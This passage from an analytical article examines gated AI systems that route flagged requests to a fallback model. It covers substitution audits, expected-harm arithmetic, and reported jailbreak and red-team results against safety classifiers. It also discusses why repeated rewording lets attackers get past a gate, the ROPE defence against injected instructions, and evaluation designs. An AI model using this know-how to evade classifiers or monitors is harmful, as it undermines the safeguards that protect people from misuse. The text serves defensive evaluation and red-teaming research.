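An answer with 32 units of excess surprisal and a variance of 64 scores 32/√64 = 4. The test then adjusts the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, until the batch's scores average about zero. This corrects for most of the effect of a provider's settings. Finally, the test counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the provider if it has more of them than honest providers normally do.

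The test flagged honest providers at most 6.9% of the time across 26 services. How often it caught dishonest ones depended heavily on which model they substituted. The table shows how often it caught a provider that advertised Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, but secretly answered some requests with another. Each audit used 200 requests with ordinary user settings.

| Substitute | 5% of requests swapped | 10% swapped | 25% swapped |
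|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows show the same model from different hosts, so a good result against one substitute doesn't guarantee a good result against a closely related model, or even the same model from another host. In a matched comparison on short answers, with 10% of requests swapped, the two older tests detected nothing.

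Other methods don't need the model's weights. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) sends fixed prompts and compares the API's token counts with reference counts, because models often split text differently. In a simulated switch from GLM-5.3 to GPT-4o mini, the difference from the reference count was zero on all five prompts before the switch and ranged from −7 to 23 after it. The test costs little to run and gives a clear signal, but it can't detect a switch between versions that count tokens in the same way. *KBF* (2026) compares a reseller's answers to questions near the limits of a model's knowledge with those from the official service.

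Finding no mismatch in such tests is only weak evidence that users are getting the model they expect. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which found mismatches at unofficial resellers, warns that passing its equality test doesn't certify that a reseller is honest, because the test covers only the sampled questions. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) adds that collecting trusted answers is expensive, that auditors have to collect them again after every model update, and that providers can forge some fingerprints.

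These methods are poorly suited to detecting a hidden intent gate. If Fable 5's safeguard had affected 0.03% of an auditor's 200 requests, the auditor would have expected 0.06 weakened answers. An auditor could do better by asking only about frontier AI development, but would then need normal Fable 5 answers to the same questions for comparison. Those would be hard to get, because the official service is the one under suspicion and Anthropic doesn't publish the weights. A weakened Fable 5 would also probably count tokens the same way as the normal one, so token counts would be unlikely to reveal it. *API-TAIL* treats an added system prompt as a legitimate setting, so it might also accept a safeguard that worked by changing the prompt.

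An outside auditor could instead look for a drop in performance by giving Fable similar tasks inside and outside the restricted subject. If the success rate fell from 80% to 60%, about 80 tasks of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% with the same probability would take about 1,100 of each. Even then, the auditor would have to show that the restricted tasks weren't simply harder.

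## Why the boundary attracts attack

A request x lies on a gate's boundary if a small change to it would move its score g(x) across the threshold t and flip the verdict. Some small changes alter what the sender wants, such as asking how to exploit a flaw instead of how to patch it, and a gate should respond to those. Others alter only the wording, like the change of tone between the two questions about igniting fireworks.

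Attackers focus on the boundary because a small change in score there can change which model answers. If the threshold is 0.5, a request that scores 0.49 gets the same main model as one that scores 0.01. An attacker who lowers a score from 0.51 to 0.49 therefore gains everything the main model can add, while lowering it from 0.9 to 0.7 gains nothing.

How much that is depends on the task. Anthropic tested Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without the gate, against Opus 4.8, the fallback model for hacking requests:

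| Task | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a working exploit for an old version of Firefox | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| Steps completed towards exploiting Chrome's JavaScript engine | 78% | 40% |
| Reproducing a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |

People have a strong reason to evade the classifier if they want a Firefox exploit, but little reason if they want to reproduce a known flaw. The reward for evading it also grows when the main model improves and the fallback doesn't, as happened when Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and kept Opus 4.8 as its fallback for hacking.

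Honest users have the same incentive on a smaller scale. A programmer whose harmless request goes to Opus 4.8 will reword it and try again, so an operator can't treat every reworded request as an attack. OpenAI lists a related problem among its remaining risks, in which false alarms fill the review queue and can delay the discovery of a real attacker.

An operator can make the boundary less rewarding to attack by moving it away from the dangerous requests, which is the purpose of Fable's safety margin. Anthropic blocks the uses it considers high-risk and also a large fraction of low-risk dual-use requests, such as scanning public systems. Someone who gets just past the classifier may therefore gain only help with a routine scan.

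### The harm that gets through

Let m be the miss rate, the share of harmful requests that the gate lets through. Let H(main) be the average harm when the main model answers such a request, and H(fallback) the average harm when the fallback model does. The expected harm per harmful request is

m · H(main) + (1 − m) · H(fallback)

Suppose the miss rate m is 2%, H(main) is 100 and H(fallback) is 5. The expected harm is 0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × 5 = 6.9. Halving the miss rate lowers it only to 5.95, and a perfect classifier would still leave 5.

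Improving the classifier cannot reduce total harm below what the fallback model causes. In this example, 4.9 of the 6.9 units come from requests the classifier caught. A fallback model half as harmful would bring the total down to 4.45, which is lower than a perfect classifier could achieve with the original fallback.

One of Anthropic's tests suggests that the floor can be fairly high for simple tasks. An automated attacker had up to 400 turns to get a model to complete a short offensive task. It succeeded on 57% of the tasks with Opus 4.8 under that model's default safeguards, and on 5% with Fable 5. The 5% presumably counts only Fable's own work, because rerouted requests would have gone to Opus 4.8, which the attacker could often manipulate. Anthropic notes that the tasks were mostly simple, sometimes no more than encrypting files on a remote server, so the 57% doesn't measure serious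 danger. Blocking flagged requests instead of rerouting them wouldn't remove the floor as long as the attacker can use Opus 4.8 directly.

The average miss rate can also be very misleading, because attackers choose what they send. When Anthropic ran the Chrome test with Fable 5's safeguards on, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, a miss rate below 1%. (The flags came after 27 turns on average, so Fable had already done some work, which the formula ignores.) But that benchmark measures skill at exploitation, not at evading safeguards.

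Suppose a gate always catches 98% of the possible wordings of a harmful request and always misses the other 2%. For senders who pick their wording without thinking about the gate, the miss rate is 2%. But an attacker who has found one of the weak wordings gets past the gate every time, which raises the expected harm of that attacker's requests from 6.9 to 100.

Persistence has a similar effect. The UK AI Security Institute spent about ten hours attacking the monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had set to block for the test. With up to 200 tries per prompt, the institute's jailbreak had a 77.8% success rate on a set of forbidden cyber prompts. If every try had the same independent chance, a success rate of 0.75% per try would produce that result. A patient attacker can therefore get past a gate that stops more than 99% of attempts, unless the operator notices the failed ones. This is a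 good reason to count strikes against accounts, as OpenAI does. Anthropic keeps Fable traffic for 30 days partly to investigate attacks that span many requests.

### Could a gate make the main model careless?

A developer that relies on a classifier might put less effort into making the main model cautious. Training a model to refuse can make it less helpful, and the developer may reason that the classifier will catch the dangerous requests. Each dangerous request the classifier missed would then do more harm.

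If the main model refuses a share r of the harmful requests that reach it, the first term of the formula becomes m · (1 − r) · H(main). With the same numbers as before, the total is 5.1 if the model refuses 90% of them and 5.9 if it refuses 50%. Making the model that much less cautious would add nearly as much to the total as halving the miss rate removed.

The usual reply is defence in depth, combining several imperfect protections so that one can stop what another misses. Anthropic says it trains Fable to decline dangerous requests and also reviews past use for patterns of misuse. OpenAI likewise combined refusal training with classifiers in Codex, so neither company claims to rely on the classifier alone.

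In tests without the gates, GPT-5.3-Codex followed OpenAI's cyber policy slightly less often than its fallback, the reasoning version of GPT-5.2, but was more helpful with legitimate security work. The main model was therefore slightly less cautious than the fallback on cybersecurity, the subject the gate covers.

Anthropic's models also became somewhat less cautious on one broad test, which measures how often a model avoids helping with harmful requests across 16 policy areas and seven languages. Opus 4.8 avoided helping 97.5% of the time, Mythos 5 97.1%, and Fable 5.1, with its gate off, 94.7%. But most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and its immediate predecessor, Opus 5, came from questions about illegal drugs, which Fable's gate doesn't cover, so reliance on the gate is unlikely to explain that part. Anthropic graded strictly, and the instructions in the Claude app raised Fable 5.1's score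 to 99.5%.

Longer conversations provide better evidence for the worry. Mythos 5.1 handled conversations about biological weapons, a subject the gate covers, less well than Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote that the app's instructions and its production safeguards helped make up for such declines. However, Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models, and the differences could be ordinary variation between models. A proper test would train two copies of one model, only one of them on the assumption that a gate would be in place, and compare how they behave without the gate.

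### What testers have found

In Anthropic's best-known result, outsiders spent over 1,000 hours on a bug bounty, a competition that rewards breaking the safeguards, and found no universal jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unlocks most or all of the blocked tasks, and so removes the boundary for a whole subject.

Participants spent those hours attacking Opus 4.8, not Fable 5. Anthropic had fitted Opus 4.8 with the same classifier as Fable 5 and a similar probe. Participants made about 100,000 attempts and completed two of the simpler individual tasks. Anthropic's estimate of the hours implies an average of one attempt every 36 seconds, so few can have been elaborate. A smaller private competition on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, none of them successful. Participants couldn't use the API, which ruled out heavily automated attacks.

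The UK AI Security Institute made more progress against Fable 5's final safeguards. Within a few hours it had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, it could sometimes get Fable through several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably through a whole one. The institute called these results interim and warned against comparing Fable with other models based on how long the attacks took. It was still testing when Anthropic released the model.

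An unnamed Anthropic partner had found that Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's harmful single-message cyber requests, even with 30 publicly known jailbreaks. The institute's success within hours suggests that resistance to known techniques is weak evidence of resistance to new ones. Another tester, Trajectory Labs, needed five days to adapt a strategy that got Opus 4.8, which had safeguards like Fable's, to exploit a Firefox flaw.

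At launch, Anthropic called complete prevention of universal jailbreaks "likely impossible" and said it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale. Three days later, its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said that testers would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, and that probably no provider could yet achieve perfect resistance.

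In 1,375 hours, OpenAI's testers found six universal jailbreaks, which worked on all six of OpenAI's example prompts, and 14 jailbreaks that worked on at least four. In another 2,151 hours, they found 132 cases in which the monitor failed to block something it should have. The tests differed too much to compare these numbers directly with Anthropic's, which look much better. OpenAI's testers attacked the monitor on earlier models, and a jailbreak had to work on only six prompts to count as universal.

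OpenAI also noticed that skilled groups found universal jailbreaks faster, while less skilled groups spent longer and reported none. The hours spent attacking a gate are therefore a poor measure of how hard it is to break, and a few days of work by the UK institute may be stronger evidence than 1,000 hours by the public.

Later results for Fable are encouraging, with some caveats. When Anthropic restored Fable 5 at the start of July, it still knew of no universal jailbreak. In September, it reported no "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. That claim is narrower because a critical jailbreak must also be easy to discover and to turn into an attack, so a universal jailbreak that took experts months to find might not count.

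Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and found neither a universal jailbreak nor a way to get a complete exploit from Fable alone. Four sessions produced a working exploit, but a less capable model had supplied the critical steps. Gray Swan, a security company, ran an automated attacker that got useful information on two of 100 dual-use questions and none of 100 harmful ones. Zero successes in 100 is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%, and a determined criminal may have months rather than 74 hours.

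### A router that can only tighten

If some attacks will always succeed, the design should limit what an attacker gains when the router misclassifies a request. One way is to set a safe default policy and let the router make it stricter but never looser.

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule on AI agents that read emails and web pages and then act for the user. An attacker can plant instructions in a page, such as an order to send money to the attacker's account. ROPE sets a default rule for which sources may supply each sensitive detail of an action, such as the recipient of a payment. Before each task, a language model acting as the router reads the user's request and can replace any of these rules.

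Let D be the set of values that the default rule allows and R the set that the router's rule allows. The tighten-only version, which Ma and colleagues call the clamp, accepts the router's rule only if

R ⊆ D

so that the new rule allows nothing the default would have forbidden. Otherwise, the default stands. Suppose the default accepts only account numbers that appear in the user's request. The router may narrow this to one particular account, but it can't extend it to any account number in the user's inbox.

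Ma and colleagues compared one strong router with three cheaper ones on 60 tasks:

| Router | Rules loosened | Rules tightened | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks that succeeded with the clamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 16 | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67 | 16 | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17 | 9 | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16 | 13 | 1.6% | 0.0% |

The clamp made even the weak routers safe against these attacks, but it didn't make them useful. With no attack under way, the agent completed 36.7% of its tasks with the strong router and 20–23.3% with the weak ones. The clamp cut the weak routers' figures to 15–18.3%. With the default rules and no router, the agent completed 25%, and the rules also stopped every attack. The difference between 25% and 18.3% is only four tasks, but the direction makes sense, because a weak router that can only tighten the rules mostly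 adds mistakes.

The strong router seems to have helped mainly by identifying the people and services the user had told the agent to trust. Identifying them allows more values under the existing rules, so the router can still permit some things even in the clamped design.

The idea only partly carries over to choosing between models. Fable's gate already can only move requests from the main model to a more restricted one. But Fable defaults to its most capable version, so an attacker who defeats the gate gets full access to that version. ROPE defaults to the safe setting. The equivalent for Fable would be to send all exploit requests to Opus 4.8 unless something justified an exception, but a gate that could only tighten restrictions would never make an exception.

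Something other than the gate would therefore have to loosen restrictions, and it should rely on evidence that a sender can't produce by rewording a message, such as the identity checks used for trusted access. The text of a request could still count against the sender, for example if it states a wish to harm someone, but a claim to be an authorised tester wouldn't loosen any restrictions.

ROPE treats the user as trusted and web pages as untrusted, so its router reads only text that the attacker can't alter. An intent gate can't have this advantage, because the user whose text it must read may be the attacker.

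Models are also harder to rank than ROPE's rules. Anthropic considers Opus 5 safe enough for flagged biology requests but not for flagged hacking requests, so "stricter" has to be defined separately for each subject. A conversation that triggered both classifiers would end up on Opus 4.8, and a rule that never loosened would keep it there even if both verdicts were false alarms. Fable drops the record of a reroute after about an hour, giving up some of that strictness so that one mistake doesn't determine which model handles the rest of a long project.

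## How to evaluate a gated system

A test of "Claude Fable 5" can cover either the model (the weights Fable 5 shares with Mythos 5) or the whole gated system. Evaluators test the model with the gate off. In a safeguards-on evaluation, they send each request through the whole system and score whichever answer comes back.

Anthropic writes in the June 2026 system card that its alignment assessment for Fable 5 "focuses on the model itself", and that the main results leave out the effects of the safeguards and of switching between models. Those results came from the roughly 2,900 simulated investigations of Mythos 5 that also produced its personality scores.

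Testing only the model that answers when the gate doesn't fire shows how the system handles most user requests. It also gives an idea of how the system would respond if the gate missed a request it should have caught. It doesn't show how the system treats a rerouted request, whether the gate fires on the right requests, or what happens to a long task when a second model takes over.

In the launch announcement, Anthropic reasoned that Fable 5's level of alignment "will be similar" to Mythos 5's because the underlying model is the same. This reasoning holds for ordinary requests but not for rerouted ones, which Opus 4.8 answered. The conclusion was probably still right at launch, since Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 had similar overall scores for misaligned behaviour. But a developer who paired the same main model with a badly behaved fallback couldn't draw the same conclusion.

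Testing the whole system can also reveal almost nothing about the gate. When Anthropic tested the full Fable 5 system on harmful messages in 16 policy areas, the system responded safely to 96.9% of them, about the same share as Mythos 5 without the gate. Fable's gate covers only a few of those areas, so most of the messages probably never reached the fallback model.

The companion test used harmless messages on sensitive subjects and counted refusals. Fable 5 refused 0.01% of them and Opus 4.8 refused 0.35%. The refusal rate doesn't measure how often Fable's gate flags harmless messages by mistake, because a message that the gate reroutes and Opus 4.8 answers doesn't count as a refusal. A system with many false alarms could therefore still get a perfect score. To find them, an evaluator has to count reroutes as well as refusals.

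### The safeguards-on audit

Anthropic ran a smaller audit with the safeguards on. An investigator model probed Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, each behind the misuse classifiers Anthropic was using in early June. When the classifiers blocked a request to Fable 5, Opus 4.8 answered it, as in the real product.

The investigator was a "helpful-only" variant of Opus 4.8, without the usual training to refuse. It received only the main audit's scenarios designed to draw a model into misuse, and it could take at most 50 actions in each. Anthropic ran about 440 investigations per model, each generally containing many conversations. A judge then scored the results on the main audit's misuse measures, such as help with fraud, help with biological weapons and accepting claims of authority that the model can't check.

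Overall, Fable 5 appeared less susceptible to misuse than Opus 4.8 or the other recent models. Requests fell back to Opus 4.8 in over half of the transcripts.

This is good evidence that the safeguards helped, but it's puzzling that Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8. Without the safeguards, Mythos 5 was about as susceptible to misuse as Opus 4.8. When the safeguards flagged a request, Opus 4.8 answered it instead of Fable. If Opus 4.8 responded to those requests as it normally would, the switch couldn't make the system much safer than Opus 4.8 alone.

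Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. Switching models may disrupt an attack that the investigator has built up over several messages, because the second model didn't write the earlier replies and may be less likely to continue them. Mythos 5 may also have been the safer model on the misuse requests that the gate let through. Only the first explanation would suggest that any change of model is useful, even to one that is no more cautious.

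The published scores pool Fable 5's answers with Opus's, so they don't show how Fable 5 handled the requests its gate missed. The main model's own caution matters most for those requests. Scoring the conversations that stayed on Fable 5 separately would show how it handled them.

The figure of "over half" is far higher than the launch figure of under 5% for ordinary sessions because the investigator was trying to cause trouble and its conversations gave the gate many chances to fire. Anthropic therefore also reported blocks per message and per investigation. The rate per message comes closest to measuring the gate itself, while the rate per investigation depends heavily on how persistent the investigator is.

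The audit has some other limits:

- It included only attempts at misuse, so it provides no evidence on how the system treats ordinary users, or on destructive coding and dishonesty, where Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 differ.
- It used one investigator model. The main audit used two, which let Anthropic check that its conclusions didn't depend on the choice.
- Fifty actions is short for an attack. Anthropic's automated attacker in the cyber tests had up to 400 turns.
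- The classifiers changed within a month.

For Fable 5.1, Anthropic compared safeguards on about 720 scenarios. All were conversations, and the investigator made up the results of any tools the model used. This approach covers more situations, but a simulated computer is a weaker test of what a coding agent does to somebody's files after a handover.

### Four cells instead of one average

A more informative design runs both versions on every test request, whatever the gate decides, and records the gate's verdict separately. The results fall into four cells:

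| | Gate doesn't fire | Gate fires |
|---|---|---|
| Main model answers | Normal service | What a miss would do |
| Fallback model answers | What a wider gate would cost | Normal service |

Users normally see only two of the four combinations of model and request type, the main model on unflagged requests and the fallback model on flagged ones. An ordinary evaluation with safeguards on averages those two and leaves out the main model on flagged requests and the fallback model on unflagged ones. The omitted combinations determine how much damage the system does when the gate makes a mistake and how much it loses if the operator makes the gate stricter.

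Suppose two systems each receive 1,000 test requests, and the gate flags 100 of them. A grader marks an answer as acceptable if it is useful for a harmless request or safe for a harmful one. The numbers are invented:

| Acceptable answers | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Main model, 900 unflagged requests | 96% | 96% |
| Fallback model, 100 flagged requests | 90% | 90% |
| **Average that users get** | **95.4%** | **95.4%** |
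| Main model, 100 flagged requests | 85% | 20% |
| Fallback model, 900 unflagged requests | 95% | 70% |

A safeguards-on evaluation would give both systems 95.4%. But if the gate had missed ten of the flagged requests, System A's main model would be expected to give 1.5 unacceptable answers to them, and System B's would be expected to give eight. An evaluator who looked only at the average wouldn't know that System B depends almost entirely on its gate.

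The main model's results on flagged requests only estimate what would happen if the gate missed a request. The requests that get past a gate aren't typical of the ones it catches, since an attacker may have disguised them, and a disguise that gets past the gate might also make the main model less cautious. Evaluators should therefore include disguised versions of the same requests. It also helps to score harmless flagged requests separately, because comparing the main model's answers with the fallback's on those requests shows how much worse an answer users get after a false alarm.

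Anthropic has much of the data for such a table because it can run Mythos 5, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on the same tasks. Anthropic did this with Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 coding tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. Each model tried every task five times, for 445 trials in all:

| | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |
| Trials that fell back to Opus 4.8 | None | 20.9% | Not applicable |

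If the gate had picked trials at random and Opus 4.8 had done as well on them as it usually does, Fable 5 would have scored

0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7 = 86.9%

Fable 5 scored 84.3%, which was 3.7 points below Mythos 5. If it matched Mythos 5 on the trials it kept, the whole deficit came from the 20.9% of trials that were rerouted. The system must then have scored about 18 points lower than Mythos 5 on those trials (3.7 ÷ 0.209), whereas Opus 4.8 scored only 5.3 points lower across the whole test.

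The 3.7-point difference between the two runs has three plausible explanations. The gate may reroute the tasks on which Opus 4.8 is weakest compared with Mythos 5. Opus 4.8 may have struggled to finish work that another model had started. Or the difference may be luck, since it isn't statistically significant for runs of this size. Scoring Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 separately on the roughly 93 rerouted trials would help distinguish the first explanation from the second.

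Outsiders can't fill in the whole table. They can run Opus 4.8 on any request, but they can't test Fable's weights on flagged requests unless Anthropic gives them access to the Mythos version. The UK AI Security Institute had that access before launch, but most benchmark organisations didn't, so the developer or a tester it trusts has to fill in the missing cell.

### Testing the gate itself

The four cells show what each version would do with a request, but evaluators also need to know how well the gate sorts requests.

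Matched pairs are a good way to test whether the classifier responds to harm or to topic. Each pair has a harmful request and a harmless one that are as similar as possible, such as a request to exploit a weakness in a login page and a request to fix it. The wording must show which request is harmful, since no classifier can distinguish identical messages.

Suppose an evaluator has 200 pairs and gets these verdicts:

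| Verdicts on the pair | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Flags both | 145 |
| Flags only the harmful request | 45 |
| Flags only the harmless request | 5 |
| Flags neither | 5 |

The gate flagged 190 of the 200 harmful requests, or 95%. But it sorted only 45 of the 200 pairs correctly, or 22.5%, because it also flagged 150 of the harmless requests. This gate mostly detects a request's subject. The operator may have intended this, as with Fable's biology gate, but users should then know that explaining a harmless purpose won't help them much.

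A second test measures how often a verdict flips when the evaluator rewords a request without changing its meaning. If the gate flags a share q of the possible wordings of a request, the chance that two random wordings get different verdicts is

2q(1 − q)

Suppose two gates each flag 10% of messages. The first flags every wording of 10% of requests and no wording of the rest, while the second flags one in ten wordings of every request. The first always gives two wordings of the same request the same verdict, but the second gives them different verdicts 18% of the time. Users would reasonably find the second gate arbitrary.

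For harmful requests, an evaluator should also report how many have at least one wording that gets through, because an attacker needs only one. People should check that the rewordings keep the original meaning. Otherwise the test will penalise a gate for responding to a real change in the request.

Evaluators should also break error rates down by user group. Anthropic lists language among the blind spots of its audit, since most of the investigations are in English and could underweight problems that are more common in other languages. This breakdown requires large samples. An evaluator needs about 1,100 harmless requests from each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-alarm rates of 2% and 4%.

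The kind of work matters at least as much as the language. Endor Labs, a software security company, gave Fable 5 200 security-relevant coding tasks and saw no refusals at all, despite users' complaints about the gate. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects results from several other testers. Together with Anthropic's own figures, they show how widely the rate varied:

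| What Fable 5 was given | Share rerouted or refused |
|---|---|
| Endor Labs' secure coding tasks | 0% |
| Ordinary sessions at launch | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index | About 8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 20.9% |
| Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents | About 35% |
| Conversations in Anthropic's misuse audit | Over 50% |
| ProgramBench, which involves reconstructing compiled programs | 100% |

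Most of the variation probably comes from the tasks themselves, but some may come from how the testers counted. A tool that reroutes requests automatically doesn't produce a refusal, so a tester who looks only for refusals could miss reroutes. No single figure from this table describes Fable's reroute rate, and a software company would learn more by running a few hundred of its own requests.

Long sessions need a separate test because a request that starts on one model can finish on another. An evaluator could run each task in four ways: with the main model throughout, with the fallback throughout, with a handover at the point where the gate triggers it, and with that handover followed by a return to the main model. If the handover does worse than the fallback alone, the switch itself is causing damage. The evaluator should check whether the task succeeded, whether the second model carried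 out commitments made earlier in the session, and whether the user learned of the change.

Existing tests cover very long sessions and groups of agents working together poorly. The audit run with safeguards on stopped after 50 actions, and Anthropic acknowledges that its coverage of both is limited.

### Why old results go stale

A gated system can change substantially while the weights of every model in it stay the same. If the gate reroutes a share r of requests, the average score is

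average = (1 − r) × (main model's score on unflagged requests) + r × (fallback's score on flagged requests)

A new classifier changes r. It also changes which requests are in each group, so both scores in the formula can change even if neither model does. For this reason, Anthropic describes some of its Fable 5 results as a "point-in-time snapshot" from early June.

The June tests of the whole system don't describe what biologists get today. Anthropic added a cyber classifier in July and narrowed the biology rules in August. The fallback model also changed. Under the June system card, flagged biology requests go to the most recent Opus model, which is now Opus 5, whose system card Anthropic published on July 24.

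*Judge the whole stack, not the model card* (Saxton, 2026) reports that the July change lowered Fable 5's score on BridgeBench's debugging test from 86.2 to 25.9 after the model's return. Only three of the 12 tasks had reached Fable 5, because the new classifier had rerouted the other nine, and the benchmark scored each of those as zero. People online had concluded from the drop that Anthropic had weakened the model.

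Saxton took these figures from a July 3 Decrypt article by Jose Antonio Lanz, so this account of the test is second-hand. If all 12 tasks counted equally and nine scored zero, three perfect answers would give only 25.0, not the reported 25.9, so the benchmark may weight its tasks unequally or calculate its score in some other way. The explanation is still broadly convincing, because a model that received only a quarter of the tasks couldn't have scored much above a quarter of the points.

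Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* provides a first-hand measurement of the same change. Mercor runs the APEX benchmarks of professional work, and tested Fable 5 both in June and after its return:

| Share of tasks solved at the first attempt | June | After July 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Software: connecting systems together | 61.3% | 59.3% |
| Software: debugging from logs and other records | 69.7% | 50.3% |
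| Professional services, done by an AI agent | 43.6% | 43.3% |

Fable 5's combined score on the two kinds of software task fell by about ten points, to 54.8%. Its fallback, Opus 4.8, scored 45.3%, so Fable 5 lost about half of its lead. This is a serious loss, but much smaller than the collapse on BridgeBench.

Nearly all of the loss was in debugging. Mercor wrote that the re-released model seemed to struggle with diagnosis. But Anthropic had warned that the new classifier would flag more harmless debugging requests, so it is more likely that the gate fired more often on these tasks. A count of the rerouted tasks in each category would confirm this. A company that mainly debugs software would have experienced the update very differently from one that mainly does office work.

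Retesting takes much less computation with the four-cell design. If an evaluator has saved both models' answers to every request, they can test a change to the classifier without rerunning either model, because they need only the new verdicts to see which saved answer each user would now receive. Suppose the gates of Systems A and B both become stricter and flag another 100 of the 900 requests they used to let through. If those requests are typical, System A's average barely changes, from 95.4% to 95.3%, while System B's falls to 92.8%.

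Reusing saved answers works for single questions. In a long task, a handover from one version of the model to another changes everything that follows, so the evaluator has to run the task again.

### Scores with and without reroutes

The BridgeBench result shows how much can depend on the scoring rule. Take an invented run of 100 tasks, in which the main model handles 70 and solves 56, and the gate reroutes 30, of which the fallback model solves 15. There are at least four ways to score it:

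| Scoring rule | Score | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Count the fallback's answers | 71% | What somebody using the apps gets |
| Count reroutes as failures | 56% | What a developer gets from an API that blocks flagged requests |
| Leave out rerouted tasks | 80% | How good the main model is at tasks the gate allows |
| Count reroutes as successes | 86% | The most the main model could have scored |

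Each of these scores can be right for some purpose. Counting reroutes as failures is fair to a developer who has to handle blocked requests, but it understates the model's skill. Leaving them out may overstate the main model's skill by removing the hardest subjects, so rival models should be scored on the same 70 tasks.

Counting refusals as successes makes sense when a test is meant to measure how dangerous a model could be. OpenAI does this when deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. On one test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 30% of the time, compared with 8.3% for GPT-5.3-Codex. Scoring these responses as failures made GPT-5.2 look less knowledgeable than it was, so an attacker who got past the refusals would have found a more capable model than the score suggested.

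Independent testers of Fable 5 made different choices. Artificial Analysis counted Opus 4.8's answers and published a single blended score. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* explains that the company also used Opus 4.8 as a fallback because the API refused so many questions, especially about biology and hacking. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Vals AI then published a second set of scores with every refusal counted as a failure:

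| Vals AI's results for Fable 5 | With fallback | Refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Overall index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 93.18% | 55.56% |

The overall score hardly moved, but the science score fell from second place to 94th. It dropped by about 38 points, all from questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 answered correctly. Opus 4.8 therefore gave at least 38% of the answers behind the second-place score credited to Fable 5. Publishing the scores both with and without Opus 4.8's answers lets readers see this, whereas either score alone would give them a poor idea of the system.

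Agents' Last Exam reports that Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, while tasks that involved a handover had a pass rate of 17.6%. The gate doesn't seem to have picked tasks that were harder in general, because GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 24.0% of the full set. This comparison makes it more likely that the handovers lowered Fable 5's results.

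Those figures also seem inconsistent with the reported 35% handover rate. Fable 5's overall pass rate was 22.0%. If every task counts equally, combining 22.8% and 17.6% gives that result only when about 15% of tasks involve a handover. The testers may have counted refusals and handovers differently, or given some tasks more weight. The number of tasks behind each percentage could help explain the discrepancy.

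Claude Code records a switch between models in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model they were scoring. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic keeps Fable prompts for 30 days and the foundation didn't want to hand over its private questions.

Leaderboards have begun to include the fallback in a model's name. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists one entry as "Claude Fable 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, Max Effort, Opus 4.8 Fallback)". For several other tests, the same digest lists only "Claude Fable 5", so readers can't tell whether the classifier sent any of those prompts to the fallback.

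Anthropic's results table mixes the two kinds of test. It gives scores for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on some coding benchmarks, and those scores are nearly identical (80.3% and 80% on SWE-bench Pro, for example). For several science and health tests, it gives only Mythos 5's score, which most readers can't get from the product available to them. Anthropic left Fable 5 out of ProgramBench because the cyber classifiers block the core of the task, so Fable 5's score would in effect have been Opus 4.8's.

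The report on Terminal-Bench is better because it includes the scores of the main model, the fallback and the gated system, and the share of trials rerouted. It would be better still if it also included the date, the product tested and separate results for trials that were rerouted and trials that weren't. For the invented run of 100 tasks, a full entry might read: "Fable 5 in the Claude apps, July 3, with Opus 4.8 as fallback: 71 of 100 tasks solved, 56 of 70 by Fable 5 alone and 15 of 30 after a reroute."
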